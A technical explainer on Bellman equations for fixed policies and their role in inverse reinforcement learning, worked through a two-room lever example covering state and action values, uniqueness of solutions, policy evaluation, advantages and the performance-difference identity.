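# Bellman equations for a fixed policy and their use in inverse reinforcement learning

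## Background: decision processes, policies and the inverse problem

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's goals, expressed as a reward, from its behaviour. The reward is a number that scores each step of the agent's activity. Ordinary reinforcement learning takes the reward as given and looks for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. The agent may be a driver, an animal, a firm or a computer program.

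The forward and inverse problems both use the Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who built the theory of dynamic programming on recursions of this kind in the 1950s. When an agent follows a fixed policy, the long-run value of its current state equals its immediate reward plus the expected discounted value of the next state. This equation is linear for a fixed policy, so it is easy to compute values from rewards or rewards from values. However, an observer sees the agent's actions rather than these values, and needs a theory of how agents choose actions before the equation can be used to infer rewards.

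Someone who only wants to reproduce behaviour can copy the actions without inferring the reward, which is called imitation learning. The reward becomes useful when circumstances change. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy useless, while the reward behind it still applies. Economists infer rewards for the same reason. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied so little that researchers could not observe the effect of a cut in past data. They therefore used Danish car owners' choices under the high tax to estimate their preferences, and computed what the same people would do under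 lower taxes. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer what travellers value in a route, and the resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

### The decision process

The usual model of the agent's environment is a Markov decision process (MDP). In a small example, the agent is in one of two rooms, A or B, and each room has the same two levers. From either room, lever 1 leads to B and lever 2 leads to A. At every step the agent pulls one lever and receives a reward of 1 if it was in B before the pull, or 0 if it was in A.

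| Room | Lever | Next room | Reward | Observed agent pulls it with probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | B | 0 | 1 |
| A | 2 | A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | B | 1 | 1 |
| B | 2 | A | 1 | 0 |

The rooms are the *states* of this process and the levers are its *actions*. The *transition probabilities*, written P(s′|s,a), give the chance of landing in state s′ after taking action a in state s. Here they are all 0 or 1. For example, P(B|A,1) = 1 because lever 1 never fails. If lever 1 slipped one time in ten and left the agent where it was, P(B|A,1) would be 0.9 and P(A|A,1) would be 0.1.

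"Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. Suppose lever 1 jammed after three pulls in a row. The probabilities for the next room would then also depend on earlier pulls, so a model whose state is only the room would not be Markov. The standard fix is to add the number of consecutive pulls of lever 1 to the state.

The last ingredient is the *discount factor* γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, which economists usually write β. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by γ. In the two rooms γ = 0.9, so a reward of 1 counts for 0.9 if it comes one step from now and for about 0.35 if it comes ten steps from now. Adding up a whole stream of rewards in this way gives the *discounted return*:

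r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where r₀ is the reward at the present step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. Because γ is below 1 the sum stays finite even though the process never ends. One can read the discount as impatience, or as a constant risk that everything stops: an agent with γ = 0.9 behaves as if each step had one chance in ten of being the last. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward matters.

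### Policies

A *stationary policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s, and these probabilities are the same at every time step. The agent in the example always pulls lever 1, so π(1|A) = π(1|B) = 1. An agent that chose its lever by tossing a fair coin would also have a stationary policy, with every probability equal to one half. An agent that pulled lever 1 on even-numbered steps and lever 2 on odd-numbered steps would not have a stationary policy, because its choice would depend on the time step.

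Considering only stationary policies loses little. With an endless future and a constant discount factor, an agent that returns to room A faces the same problem it faced there before, so a rule that was best then is still best. This would not hold with a deadline, because the best action in a room may be different with two steps left than with two hundred.

The vocabulary varies between fields. Rawat and Rust point out that economists tend to keep "policy" for what governments do and use "decision rule" instead. Game theorists would call a randomised policy a mixed strategy and a deterministic one a pure strategy.

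Once the policy is fixed, there are no decisions left in the model. Averaging the transition probabilities over the agent's choices gives the chance of moving from one state to another:

P_π(s′|s) = Σₐ π(a|s) P(s′|s,a)

The observed agent always goes to B from either room, while the coin-tosser goes to each room half the time. Under either policy, the states form a chain that evolves without further choices and yields a reward at each step, so every starting state has a definite expected discounted return.

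### Three ways of writing a reward

Papers on IRL differ in what they let the reward depend on. Arora and Doshi list three forms: R(s) depends on the state alone, r(s,a) on the state and the action, and r(s,a,s′) on the state, the action and the resulting state. The first suits an agent that cares only which room it is in. The second can also express a dislike of pulling a stiff lever. The third can reward the agent for reaching B, so that it gets no reward if the lever slips. In the two-room example, the three forms involve two, four and eight separate numbers, respectively.

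As long as the environment stays the same, the third form adds nothing to the second. The agent must choose its action before it learns where it will land, so only the average over landing places can affect the choice:

r(s,a) = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) r(s,a,s′)

*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) makes this point and uses r(s,a) throughout. The equivalence fails when the transition probabilities change, because r(s,a) is an average weighted by them. If the agent receives a prize of 1 for each arrival in B, then r(A,1) is 1 with a sound lever and 0.9 with the worn lever. An observer who inferred the value 1 from the sound lever and applied it to the worn one would overestimate the agent's expected prize. Anyone using an inferred reward in a new environment therefore has to decide which form the agent's actual reward takes.

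Even in a fixed environment, replacing r(s,a) with R(s) assumes that the agent's reward depends only on the state and not on the action. If pulling lever 2 is tiring, no choice of R(A) and R(B) can express that, and an observer who uses R(s) will attribute the agent's avoidance of the lever to a dislike of room A. The assumption does reduce the number of unknowns, which is attractive because the inverse problem has too many.

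Some authors credit R(s) while the agent is in the state, as the example does, and others credit it on arrival. For a given run of states, the arrival version of the return is the other version minus the first reward, all divided by γ. Every policy has the same first reward from a given starting state, so both versions rank policies identically. The values differ, however, which can easily confuse a reader comparing worked examples from two papers.

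### How the inverse question arose

Engineers posed the inverse question before computer scientists did. In *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, Bellman and Kalaba (1963) started from an optimal policy and the problem's constraints, and looked for the criterion functions that lead to that policy. They found ways to solve some simple cases.

A year later the control theorist Rudolf Kalman gave a complete analysis of one class of inverse problems. He took a system with linear dynamics and a single control variable, and a control law that responds in proportion to the state. He then asked which quadratic costs would make that control law optimal. For some control laws there are none. Kalman proved that a stable law is optimal for some quadratic cost exactly when a quantity called the return difference has absolute value at least one at every frequency, which means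 that the feedback never amplifies a disturbance.

*Continuous-Time Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control Problem* (2018) explicitly separates Kalman's problem into two parts, determining whether a suitable cost exists and finding all the suitable costs. In an MDP with an unrestricted reward, existence is trivial because a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, so the only difficulty is finding all the suitable rewards.

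Economists studied the inverse problem separately from machine-learning researchers, and the close similarity between the two fields' equations became clear only later. Cao and colleagues trace the economic work through Thomas Sargent's 1978 work on the demand for labour over time. *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) then modelled how one maintenance superintendent in Madison, Wisconsin, decided when to replace engines, and gave a general algorithm for estimating models of this type.

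Russell introduced the problem to machine learning in 1998 and suggested that solving it could yield computational models of human and animal behaviour. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* formulated the problem for MDPs and characterised the set of all rewards that make a given policy optimal. For finite MDPs, they assumed that the policy is deterministic and that the reward depends only on the state. They gave two algorithms for when the observer knows the entire policy, and a third for the more realistic case where the observer has only a finite set of recorded trajectories.

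The older name, inverse optimal control, is still used, but not always with the same meaning. Arora and Doshi use it only for learning the agent's policy, whereas *Inverse stochastic optimal controls* (2020) uses it as Kalman did, for finding the criterion that makes a given policy optimal.

### The problem stated exactly

The forward problem can be written as a function. Rawat and Rust put it roughly this way: given a reward, transition probabilities and a discount factor, an agent of a specified kind will follow the policy

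π = f(r, P, γ)

The inverse problem is to find every r that satisfies this equation, with P, γ and π held fixed. If the agent is a strict maximiser, several policies may tie for best, and r must instead make π one of them. The observed agent is called the *expert* and the observer the *learner*, following a convention that Arora and Doshi describe. Despite the name, the expert may act badly.

In practice the learner rarely has π itself. It has trajectories, which record states and the actions the expert took in them. Cao and colleagues separate the statistical task of estimating the policy and transition probabilities from the inverse problem itself, which takes both as known. The estimate of π(a|s) is the number of times the expert took action a in state s divided by the number of times it visited s. Similar counts give estimates of the transition probabilities.

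Estimates based on these counts converge to the true probabilities if every state and action keeps recurring, but this condition can easily fail, as it does for the two-room expert. Started in A, the expert pulls lever 1 once, moves to B and never returns, so the record contains only one observation of what it does in A. The expert never pulls lever 2, so the learner cannot discover where that lever leads, however long it watches. The learner has to get this information some other way, such as by inspecting the machinery.

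The learner must also assume a function f, because observing the agent can't reveal it. AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) discusses three standard models of the agent. An optimal agent takes only actions with the highest attainable long-run value. A Boltzmann-rational agent takes better actions more often, with probabilities that grow exponentially in their value. A maximal-causal-entropy agent trades off reward against the randomness of its choices. Without such an assumption, the same behaviour can support opposite conclusions. An expert that tried to collect as little reward as possible, and always pulled lever 1, would leave the same record as the expert in the example. A learner that assumed it was maximising reward would wrongly conclude that it liked B.

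The expert's beliefs matter in the same way. If an expert always pulled lever 1 because it wrongly believed that the lever led to A, its choice would show a preference for A. Economists usually exclude such mistakes by assuming *rational expectations*, meaning that the agent's beliefs about transitions match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust call this a strong assumption and cite a study of professional tennis that instead infers beliefs from a known reward. The server's reward is hardly in doubt, because the server wants to win the game, so researchers can use the choice of where to serve to infer what the server believes about the chances. The discount factor is also unknown, but the learner normally takes it as given.

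In the two-room example, suppose the learner knows where the levers lead, that γ = 0.9, that the expert always pulls lever 1, and that the expert is a maximiser with correct beliefs. Only the reward column of the table is hidden. The learner must find values of r(A,1), r(A,2), r(B,1) and r(B,2) that would make such an agent pull lever 1 in both rooms. To test any candidate set of rewards, it must first calculate the discounted value, under those rewards, of pulling lever 1 for ever.

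## The value of a state under a fixed policy

The *state value* V^π(s) is the expected discounted return of an agent that starts in state s and follows policy π at every step:

V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s]

The expectation E averages over any randomness in which lever the agent pulls and which room that lever leads to. The expert in the two-room example faces no randomness. If it starts in B, it stays there and collects 1 at every step, so V(B) = 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. If it starts in A, it collects 0, moves to B and then collects the same rewards one step later, so V(A) = 0.9 × 10 = 9.

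The calculation for A reused the answer for B. The Bellman expectation equation generalises this shortcut to any policy and any number of states:

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′) ]

### From the return to the recursion

To derive the equation, split off the first reward. Let G₁ = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … be the return counted from step 1. Every term of the original return after r₀ contains at least one factor of γ, so

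V^π(s) = E[r₀ + γG₁ | s₀ = s]

The law of total expectation allows one to compute an average case by case and then average the cases. Taking the cases to be the possible first actions gives

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) ( r(s,a) + γ E[G₁ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a] )

As the derivation in *Bellman Equation for vπ(s)* points out, the expected immediate reward does not depend on the policy once the action is given. The policy still affects G₁, through all the later actions. Applying the same law to the possible next states gives

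E[G₁ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a] = Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) E[G₁ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, s₁ = s′]

The next step uses the Markov property. Once the agent is in s′, the earlier state and action have no further influence on where the levers lead, and the policy looks only at the current state. The condition can therefore drop s and a:

E[G₁ | s₀ = s, a₀ = a, s₁ = s′] = E[G₁ | s₁ = s′]

The last step uses stationarity. An agent in s′ at step 1 has the same action probabilities, transition probabilities, rewards and endless future as an agent in s′ at step 0, so its expected return is the same number:

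E[G₁ | s₁ = s′] = V^π(s′)

Substituting this back into the earlier lines gives the Bellman expectation equation.

### What fails without the two assumptions

Suppose every third consecutive pull of lever 1 misfires and leads to A, after which the count starts again. The room alone is then no longer a Markov state. An agent that starts in A and always pulls lever 1 cycles through A, B, B. When it arrives in B, its expected return is 7.01. One step later it is still in B, but its expected return is 6.68 because the next pull will misfire. B therefore has no single value V(B), which the recursion requires. As before, adding the count of pulls to the state fixes this.

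Stationarity can fail while the levers work perfectly. For the agent that pulls lever 1 on even-numbered steps and lever 2 on odd-numbered ones, being in B is worth 5.74 on an even step and 5.26 on an odd step. One can still write a recursion with a separate value for each time step:

V_t(s) = Σₐ π_t(a|s) [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V_{t+1}(s′) ]

However, the equations for step 0 contain the values at step 1 as unknowns, the equations for step 1 contain those at step 2, and so on without end. Stationarity makes V_t and V_{t+1} the same, which closes the system.

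The action probabilities may also depend on the entire history so far, as in *Dynamics* (Van Roy, 2025). *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives the recursion for this case. After a first step with state s, action a and reward r, the agent follows a new "offset" policy, which acts as the original policy would with that step already in its history. The value of s under the original policy therefore depends on the value of the next state s′ under the offset policy, which may be quite different from the original. For a stationary policy, the two policies are identical.

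The environment must also stay constant over time. Rao's lecture slides on MDPs call this time-homogeneity and list it separately from the Markov property. An environment with a lever that wears out on a fixed schedule still satisfies the Markov property, since what happens next depends only on the current room, the action and the date, but room A is worth less each year.

### One equation per state

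With the policy fixed, average the rewards over the agent's choices just as the transition probabilities were averaged to form P_π:

r_π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) r(s,a)

Stack the values into a vector V and the averaged rewards into a vector r_π, and treat P_π as a matrix with one row for each current state and one column for each next state. The whole set of equations is then

V = r_π + γP_πV

Moving the unknowns to one side gives (I − γP_π)V = r_π, where I is the identity matrix, and hence

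V = (I − γP_π)^(-1) r_π

In the two rooms this amounts to two equations in two unknowns. For the expert they are V(A) = 0.9V(B) and V(B) = 1 + 0.9V(B), with the solution 9 and 10 found above. An agent that pulls levers at random has equal chances of landing in A and B, whichever room it is in:

V(A) = 0 + 0.9 × [½V(A) + ½V(B)]

V(B) = 1 + 0.9 × [½V(A) + ½V(B)]

Subtracting one equation from the other gives V(B) = V(A) + 1, and substituting this into either equation gives V(A) = 4.5 and V(B) = 5.5. Both agents receive the same reward in room B, but the room's value is almost twice as high for the expert, who stays there.

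Unreliable levers change only the coefficients in the equations. If lever 1 slips one time in ten, the expert's equation for A becomes V(A) = 0.9 × [0.9V(B) + 0.1V(A)], and V(A) falls from 9 to about 8.90.

### Why there is exactly one solution

The formula assumes that I − γP_π has an inverse. The standard proof treats the right-hand side of the equation as an operation on guesses. Given any vector U of guessed values, one for each state, define

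B_πU = r_π + γP_πU

A solution of the Bellman equation is a vector that this operation leaves unchanged, called a *fixed point*. Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, show that the operation pulls any two guesses closer together. Let U and W be two guesses, and let d be the largest gap between them in any state. After one application, the rewards cancel and the gap in state s is

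(B_πU)(s) − (B_πW)(s) = γ Σ_s′ P_π(s′|s) [U(s′) − W(s′)]

The sum is a weighted average of gaps, and no gap is larger than d, so the sum is at most d. The new gap is therefore at most γd in every state. An operation that shrinks all distances by a fixed factor below 1 is a *contraction*.

The equation has at most one solution. If U and W were both solutions, the operation would leave them and their gap d unchanged. But the new gap is at most γd, so d ≤ γd, which is possible only if d = 0. A solution also exists. If we apply the operation repeatedly from any starting guess, each change is at most γ times the one before, so the changes add up to a finite total and the guesses converge to a limit, which the operation leaves unchanged. This is Banach's fixed-point theorem applied to values. Since the argument works for every r_π, the matrix I − γP_π always has an inverse. The derivation from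 the return showed that V^π satisfies the equation, so V^π is its only solution.

The contraction property depends on how distance is measured. Rawat and Rust state it for the optimality equation using the Euclidean norm, the square root of the summed squares. That version is false, and the two rooms are a counterexample for both Bellman equations. The guesses (0, 0) and (0, 1) are a Euclidean distance of 1 apart. After one application they differ by 0.9 in each room, a distance of about 1.27. The largest gap in any room does shrink, from 1 to 0.9. This gap is also a natural measure of accuracy. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) use it in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* because it guarantees the same precision whatever the starting state.

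The proof also needs γ to be below 1. The lecture *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, from a course on Markov decision processes, gives the solution as (I − P)^(-1) times the reward, without the discount factor. As written, that inverse never exists, because each row of P adds up to 1. I − P therefore maps any vector of equal values to zero, so adding the same constant to every entry of a solution would give another solution.

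### The inverse as a count of future visits

Replacing V on the right-hand side of V = r_π + γP_πV by the whole right-hand side, and repeating this for ever, gives a series:

V = r_π + γP_πr_π + γ²P_π²r_π + …

The matrix P_π² contains the probabilities of moving from one state to another in two steps, P_π³ those for three steps, and so on. Comparing the series with the earlier solution shows that

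(I − γP_π)^(-1) = I + γP_π + γ²P_π² + …

The entry in row s and column s′ is therefore the expected number of visits to s′ by an agent that starts in s, where a visit after t steps counts as γᵗ. The value of s is the sum, over all states s′, of this entry times the reward in s′.

| Policy | Start | Discounted visits to A | Discounted visits to B | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always lever 1 | A | 1 | 9 | 9 |
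| Always lever 1 | B | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Random levers | A | 5.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Random levers | B | 4.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Because the reward is 1 in B and 0 in A, the value in each row equals the discounted number of visits to B. The discounted visits in each row add up to 10, which is 1/(1 − γ). If we treat the discount as a one-in-ten chance that the process stops after each step, the entries are ordinary expected numbers of visits, and the process lasts ten steps on average. Dividing each row by 10 gives a probability distribution over states. Agarwal and colleagues state the corresponding result for pairs of states and actions.

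### Computing the values

Computing V^π for a given policy is called *policy evaluation*. One way to do this is to solve the linear system by elimination, which gives the exact answer apart from rounding. The number of arithmetic operations grows with the cube of the number of states, so 1,000 states require on the order of a billion operations.

The other way is to run the contraction argument as an algorithm, starting from any guess and substituting repeatedly. Each sweep through the states costs about the square of their number, or a million operations for 1,000 states, and multiplies the largest error by at most γ. After k sweeps the error is at most γᵏ times what it was at the start. For the expert, starting from zero in both rooms, the first sweeps give

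(0, 0) → (0, 1) → (0.9, 1.9) → (1.71, 2.71) → …

and the values approach (9, 10). After k sweeps from zero, each guess is the expected discounted reward over the next k steps alone, so the remaining error is the value of everything later.

The speed depends heavily on the discount factor. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a start from zero, 66 sweeps are enough to bring the error below 0.01 when γ = 0.9. At γ = 0.99 it takes up to 917 sweeps, and at γ = 0.999 about 11,500. With 1,000 states, substitution therefore takes much less computation than elimination at γ = 0.9, about as much at 0.99, and about ten times as much at 0.999. If each state leads to only a few others, each sweep takes much less computation because it can skip the zeros in P_π. A common variant overwrites each value as soon as the new one is ready, so later updates in the same sweep use the new value. This usually converges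 faster.

Without knowing the true values, one can decide when to stop by checking how much one more sweep changes the guess. This change is called the *Bellman error*, and it can be small even when the guess is poor. For example, adding 5 to both of the expert's values gives (14, 15), and one sweep changes this to (13.5, 14.5), so the Bellman error is only 0.5. The true error is at most the Bellman error divided by 1 − γ, and here it equals that bound, 0.5/0.1 = 5. Rawat and Rust make the same point about the optimality equation, and add that this kind of error is harmless to an agent choosing actions, because raising all values equally doesn't change which action is best. In the expert's sweeps, too, the difference between the rooms' values is correct after the first sweep, while the level shared by both values takes dozens more sweeps to become correct.

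Both methods require the transition probabilities. If these are unknown, one can estimate them from samples and then solve the equation as if the estimates were exact, which is what Chen and colleagues call the model-based approach. One can also skip the model and average the returns observed after visits to each state. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that this approach, Monte Carlo learning, has to wait until enough later rewards are known. Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton introduced in 1988, avoids the wait by adjusting the guess after every step:

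V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r and s′ are the reward and next state just observed, and α is a small step size. Rawat and Rust describe this as a way of solving the same linear system from random samples. Both sampling methods require observed rewards, so a learner in the inverse problem can't use either method to value the expert's policy.

### Expectation and optimality

The expectation equation holds for any stationary policy, including a terrible one. The *Bellman optimality equation* describes the highest value that any policy can achieve from each state, written V*:

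V*(s) = maxₐ [ r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V*(s′) ]

The Bellman optimality equation contains no policy, because it replaces the average over the agent's actual choices with a maximum over the available actions. "The Bellman equation", without further explanation, often means this one. Agarwal and colleagues prove that a single deterministic stationary policy achieves V* from every starting state, even when compared with policies that may randomise and depend on the past. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* presents both equations as operations on a guess at the value function. Both operations are contractions when the distance between two guesses is their largest difference at any state, so the optimality equation also has exactly one solution.

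Under the example's reward, the solution to the optimality equation is V*(A) = 9 and V*(B) = 10. These are the expert's values, so they satisfy both equations. The random agent's values satisfy only the expectation equation for its own policy. In state A, the left side of the optimality equation is 4.5, but pulling lever 1 gives 0.9 × 5.5 = 4.95 on the right.

The economics teaching project QuantEcon introduces the difference with a firm whose profits vary at random. The manager first calculates the present value of the profits with no decision to make, and then gains the option to sell the firm at any time. Suppose that the profit is 0 in a bad year and 1 in a good year, that next year is equally likely to be either, and that γ = 0.9. These are the random agent's equations again, so the firm is worth 4.5 in a bad year and 5.5 in a good one. If a buyer will always pay 5, the manager should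 sell in a bad year and keep the firm in a good one, which raises the values to 5 and 5.91. The option adds value even in a good year, when the manager doesn't use it, because a bad year may follow.

The maximum makes the optimality equation non-linear, so no single matrix inverse solves it for all rewards. For example, if the reward changes sign, so that each step in B gives −1, an optimal agent goes to A and stays there. V* then changes from 9 to 0 in A and from 10 to −1 in B, whereas the value of always pulling lever 1 only changes sign, to −9 in A and −10 in B.

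Ronald Howard's policy iteration algorithm, published in 1960, solves the non-linear equation by solving a series of linear ones. It solves the linear system to find the current policy's values, uses those values to switch each state to the action that maximises the bracket in the optimality equation, and repeats until the policy stops changing. Starting from the random agent, whose values are 4.5 and 5.5, the algorithm switches to lever 1 in both rooms. The new values are 9 and 10, and the algorithm stops because no further switch improves them. Rawat and Rust report that policy iteration generally needs only a few rounds, although each round includes a full policy evaluation.

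### Every reward has a value

The matrix (I − γP_π)^(-1) depends only on the policy, the transition probabilities and the discount factor, so a learner in the inverse problem can compute the discounted visits without knowing the reward. For a fixed policy, V^π is a linear function of the reward. Doubling every reward doubles every value, adding two reward functions adds their value functions, and adding a constant c to every reward adds c/(1 − γ) to every value.

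Suppose the learner tries a reward of x for pulling lever 1 in A and y for pulling it in B. The first two rows of the table give the expert's values under this candidate:

V(A) = x + 9y

V(B) = 10y

Every choice of x and y produces a pair of values that satisfies the expectation equation. For example, with x = 0 and y = −1, the values are −9 and −10, and the equation holds exactly in both rooms, even though the expert would then be going straight to the room with the negative reward and staying there. The rewards for lever 2 don't enter the equation, because the expert pulls it with probability zero, so the learner could set them to any number.

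If the learner could observe the expert's values, it could recover the rewards by rearranging the equation as r_π = V − γP_πV. The values 9 and 10 would give the rewards 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 and 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. But the learner sees only which levers the expert pulls. For any policy, there is one equation per state and at least two unknowns, the state's value and its reward, so the learner can find values that fit any reward it proposes. The expectation equation alone therefore rules out no reward. To reject the reward that punishes B, the learner has to compare what the expert received with what the expert would have received for pulling the other lever.

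## The value of an action, and the test for an optimal policy

The *state-action value* Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted return of an agent that starts in state s, takes action a first, and follows policy π from then on:

Q^π(s,a) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s, a₀ = a]

Suppose the expert, standing in room A, pulls lever 2 once and then goes back to always pulling lever 1. It receives a reward of 0 and is still in A one step later, where its usual policy is worth 9. So Q(A,2) = 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. Pulling lever 1 from the start is worth 9, so the single deviation lowers the value by 0.9. Economists call quantities like Q(A,2) choice-specific values, as do Rawat and Rust.

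### The state-action recursion

Once the first action is given, the expected immediate reward is r(s,a), the next state is s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), and from s′ onwards the agent follows π, which is worth V^π(s′). Hence

Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

An agent that follows π from the start draws its first action from π as well, so

V^π(s) = Σₐ π(a|s) Q^π(s,a)

Each function therefore determines the other, given the reward and the transition probabilities. Substituting the second equation into the first eliminates V^π and leaves a recursion in Q^π alone:

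Q^π(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) Σ_a′ π(a′|s′) Q^π(s′,a′)

The policy enters this equation only from the next state onwards. Agarwal and colleagues print the first of these relations with an extra average over the policy's actions in s, which must be a slip, since their matrix version is correct. The extra average would give both levers the same future value, so Q(A,2) would be 9 instead of 8.1 and the loss from deviating would disappear.

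Q(A,2) is well defined even though the expert pulls lever 2 with probability zero, because the condition a₀ = a in the definition fixes the first action regardless of what the policy would choose. Calculating Q(s,a) takes only r(s,a), P(s′|s,a) and the policy's values at the next states. The learner therefore has to know where lever 2 leads.

The example has four state-action pairs and so four equations. Let P^π be the matrix with one row and one column for each pair, whose entries are P(s′|s,a)π(a′|s′). Then

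Q^π = r + γP^πQ^π, and so Q^π = (I − γP^π)^(-1) r

The inverse exists for the same reason as in the equation for state values. Belomestny and colleagues recommend solving for V^π first and then obtaining Q^π from the one-step formula, which takes less computation. With 1,000 states and 10 actions, elimination on the system for Q^π takes about a trillion operations, compared with about a billion for V^π and ten million for the extra step to Q^π.

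### Recovering the reward from Q

Moving the discounted term to the other side gives the reward:

r(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − γ Σ_s′ P(s′|s,a) V^π(s′)

where V^π is the policy's average of Q^π. For the expert, the four state-action values are Q(A,1) = 9, Q(A,2) = 8.1, Q(B,1) = 10 and Q(B,2) = 9.1. The formula returns 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0 and 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 for the two levers in A, and 10 − 9 = 1 and 9.1 − 8.1 = 1 for the two levers in B. These are the four entries of the original reward column, including those for the lever that the expert never pulls. The state values alone could not have supplied them, because rearranging the equation for V^π recovers only the reward averaged over the policy's own actions.

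For a known policy and environment, reward functions and Q-functions correspond one to one, so any four numbers are the state-action values of exactly one reward function. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the result for bounded functions in general, so it also holds with infinitely many states. *SequenceMatch* (2023) proves a version for agents that also value randomness, adapting a proof from the IRL method IQ-Learn.

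The correspondence between rewards and Q^π is stable in both directions, but the bounds differ. Chen and colleagues show that changing every reward by at most ε changes Q^π by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 10ε in the example. In the other direction, an error of at most δ in Q^π causes an error of at most (1 + γ)δ in the recovered reward, or 1.9δ. Even a small percentage error in Q^π can matter, because state-action values are sums over many steps and are usually much larger than single rewards. A 1 per cent error in a value of 10 is 0.1, which can shift the recovered reward by 0.19 when the true rewards are only 0 and 1.

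### What behaviour reveals about Q

Observing Q^π would solve the inverse problem, but the learner observes only that the expert pulls lever 1 in both rooms. If the expert is a maximiser, Q(A,1) is at least Q(A,2) and Q(B,1) is at least Q(B,2). The learner can't tell from this how large either difference is. It also can't tell how room A compares with room B, because the expert never chooses between a lever in A and a lever in B.

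Suppose the learner guesses that lever 1 has a state-action value of 1 in both rooms and that lever 2 has a value of 0. This guess fits the behaviour as well as the true values do. The recovery formula then gives a reward of 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 for pulling lever 1 and 0 − 0.9 = −0.9 for pulling lever 2, in either room. An expert with this reward prefers lever 1 for its own sake and is indifferent between the rooms.

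The two rewards lead to opposite predictions if someone rewires the machinery so that lever 1 leads to A and lever 2 to B. An expert that wants to be in B would switch to lever 2, while an expert that likes lever 1 would keep pulling it. An expert whose choices were partly random could reveal more if it made mistakes less often when they would lose more reward. Its choice frequencies would then depend on the size of the differences in Q between actions in each room, but not on the overall level of Q there.

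### Advantages

Since behaviour is evidence about comparisons within a state, it helps to have a quantity that measures them. The *advantage* of an action is its state-action value minus the value of the state:

A^π(s,a) = Q^π(s,a) − V^π(s)

The advantage of an action a is the gain or loss from taking a once and then returning to π. The table gives the advantages for the expert and for the agent that pulls levers at random, when the reward is 1 in B and 0 in A.

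| Room | Lever | Q, expert | Advantage, expert | Q, random agent | Advantage, random agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 0 | 4.95 | 0.45 |
| A | 2 | 8.1 | −0.9 | 4.05 | −0.45 |
| B | 1 | 10 | 0 | 5.95 | 0.45 |
| B | 2 | 9.1 | −0.9 | 5.05 | −0.45 |

In every state, the advantages average to zero when weighted by the policy's action probabilities, because V^π(s) is the same weighted average of Q^π(s,a). A deterministic policy's chosen action therefore has zero advantage. If a policy randomizes among several actions, either they all have zero advantage or at least one has a positive advantage.

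Some authors, including Kakade and Langford (2002) in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, multiply all values by 1 − γ so that they lie in the same range as the rewards. On this scale, the expert's values are 0.9 and 1, and the advantage of lever 2 is −0.09.

### The performance-difference identity

An advantage describes a single deviation, but the advantages of one policy are enough to calculate how much better or worse any other policy is. For a second policy π′, let

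g(s) = Σₐ π′(a|s) A^π(s,a)

This is the average advantage, measured against π, of the actions that π′ takes in s. The identity is

V^π′ − V^π = (I − γP_π′)^(-1) g

To prove it, average Q^π(s,a) over the actions of π′. The result is the value of taking one step under π′ and then returning to π, which is r_π′ + γP_π′V^π. Subtracting V^π gives

g = r_π′ + γP_π′V^π − V^π = r_π′ − (I − γP_π′)V^π

We multiply both sides by (I − γP_π′)^(-1). The first term on the right becomes V^π′, by the solution of the Bellman expectation equation for π′, and the second becomes V^π.

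The inverse matrix contains the discounted numbers of visits under π′. The difference in value between two policies is therefore the sum, over all the states that the new policy visits, of the advantage it gains on each visit. Moving from the random agent to the expert gains 0.45 on every step, which adds up to 4.5 over ten discounted steps. This equals the difference between the expert's values (9 in A and 10 in B) and the random agent's (4.5 and 5.5). An expert that switched to always pulling lever 2 would lose 0.9 on each of ten discounted steps, so its values would fall by 9, to 0 in A and 1 in B.

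*Towards Better Training Signal* (2026) states the identity in this matrix form, with an additional term for policies that are penalized on their action probabilities. Kakade and Langford prove it by following π′ and adding and subtracting V^π at each state, which breaks the total into advantages. They are usually credited with the result, but *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026) also credits Howard's 1960 work. The proof in *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) averages the Bellman equation for Q^π over the visits of π′, and this version allows π′ to change over time.

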